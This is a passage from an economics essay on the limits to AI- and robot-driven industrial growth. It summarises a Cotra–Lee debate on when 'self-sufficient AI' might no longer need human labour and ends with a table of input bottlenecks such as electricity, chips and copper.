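They also count different tasks. Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy, including services that people buy for themselves. Binder counts only the work of making more machines, so it doesn't matter whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay, quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But it adds that many jobs survive without being essential. Machines can already pour coffee, yet customers with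 enough money still pay baristas to do it. Such jobs could slow GDP growth without limiting robot or steel production.

Tasks that need rare skills remain a greater threat to growth in machinery. If only 1,000 people can repair a vital machine and training another takes five years, a million unemployed office workers cannot add to that number for five years.

### When AI could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon the last human tasks might disappear. Full closure applied to labour is what they call "self-sufficient AI", which could maintain its power plants, mines, factories and robots, and keep expanding, even if every human died.

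Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

They disagree partly about robot bodies. Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason humanoids are not yet useful, so better AI could make existing designs far more capable. Lee doubts that any current robot has hands as sensitive as a person's, or could work for years at reasonable cost. A humanoid whose elbow motor wore out after a week would be useless for most jobs, however intelligent its software. It would also fail long before the six weeks Binder's robot needs to earn back its price.

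Lee expects that once someone has a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. The implied growth rate is similar to those in forecasts of an industrial explosion. Going from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes 16.6 doublings, or one every 7 to 14 months over that period, which is about the same as Binder's range for the whole economy. Lee's longer timeline therefore comes mostly from doubts about when a good enough robot will exist and what would still need people afterwards.

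Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. By the open-input rule, leaving 5% of the work to people would allow 4.3 doublings before labour ran short, and leaving 1% would allow 6.6. However, Lee points out that the remaining work would be spread around the world, so a mine in Chile that needs someone for the 1% its robots can't do couldn't use a worker in another country.

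Cotra asks whether AI systems might soon need only a few thousand people, wearing cameras and earpieces and following instructions. Lee thinks they would need at least millions, because robots would sometimes get stuck in mines, forests and crawl spaces or on telephone poles. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to count them and track how the number changes. Dividing each count by the output it supports would directly measure how fast the economy's need for labour is falling.

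Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines everyone in the chip industry disappearing but leaving behind the machines and textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work before then, and that future systems may be able to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly through trial and error. Cotra's argument is stronger for chip plants, where shortages make automation very profitable, than for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn many jobs without special training for each.

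### Which inputs would have to close, and when

The table assumes that existing industry is already busy, so a growing robot economy can't rely for long on outbidding other users. It may never need to produce some inputs itself, because it can replace them or make more machines without them.

| Input | How far present supply could stretch | When robots would have to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | almost no doublings for the whole economy | at once |
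| Machine tools, steel and ordinary bearings | almost none for the whole economy | at once |
| Reducers, roller screws and sensors for robots | 3 to 5 doublings of humanoid production | after a few doublings |
| Human work on the last 1–5% of tasks | 4.3 to 6.6 doublings, fewer if the work needs rare skills | after a few doublings |
| Advanced chips | disputed; perhaps about four doublings | after a few doublings, or later if older chips will do |
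| Oil | one doubling | never, if electricity replaces it |
| Copper | about three doublings | perhaps never, if aluminium replaces most of it |
| Dysprosium for magnets | rising costs within one to three doublings | perhaps never, if other motors are good enough |
| Personal services by people | not needed to make more machines | perhaps never |
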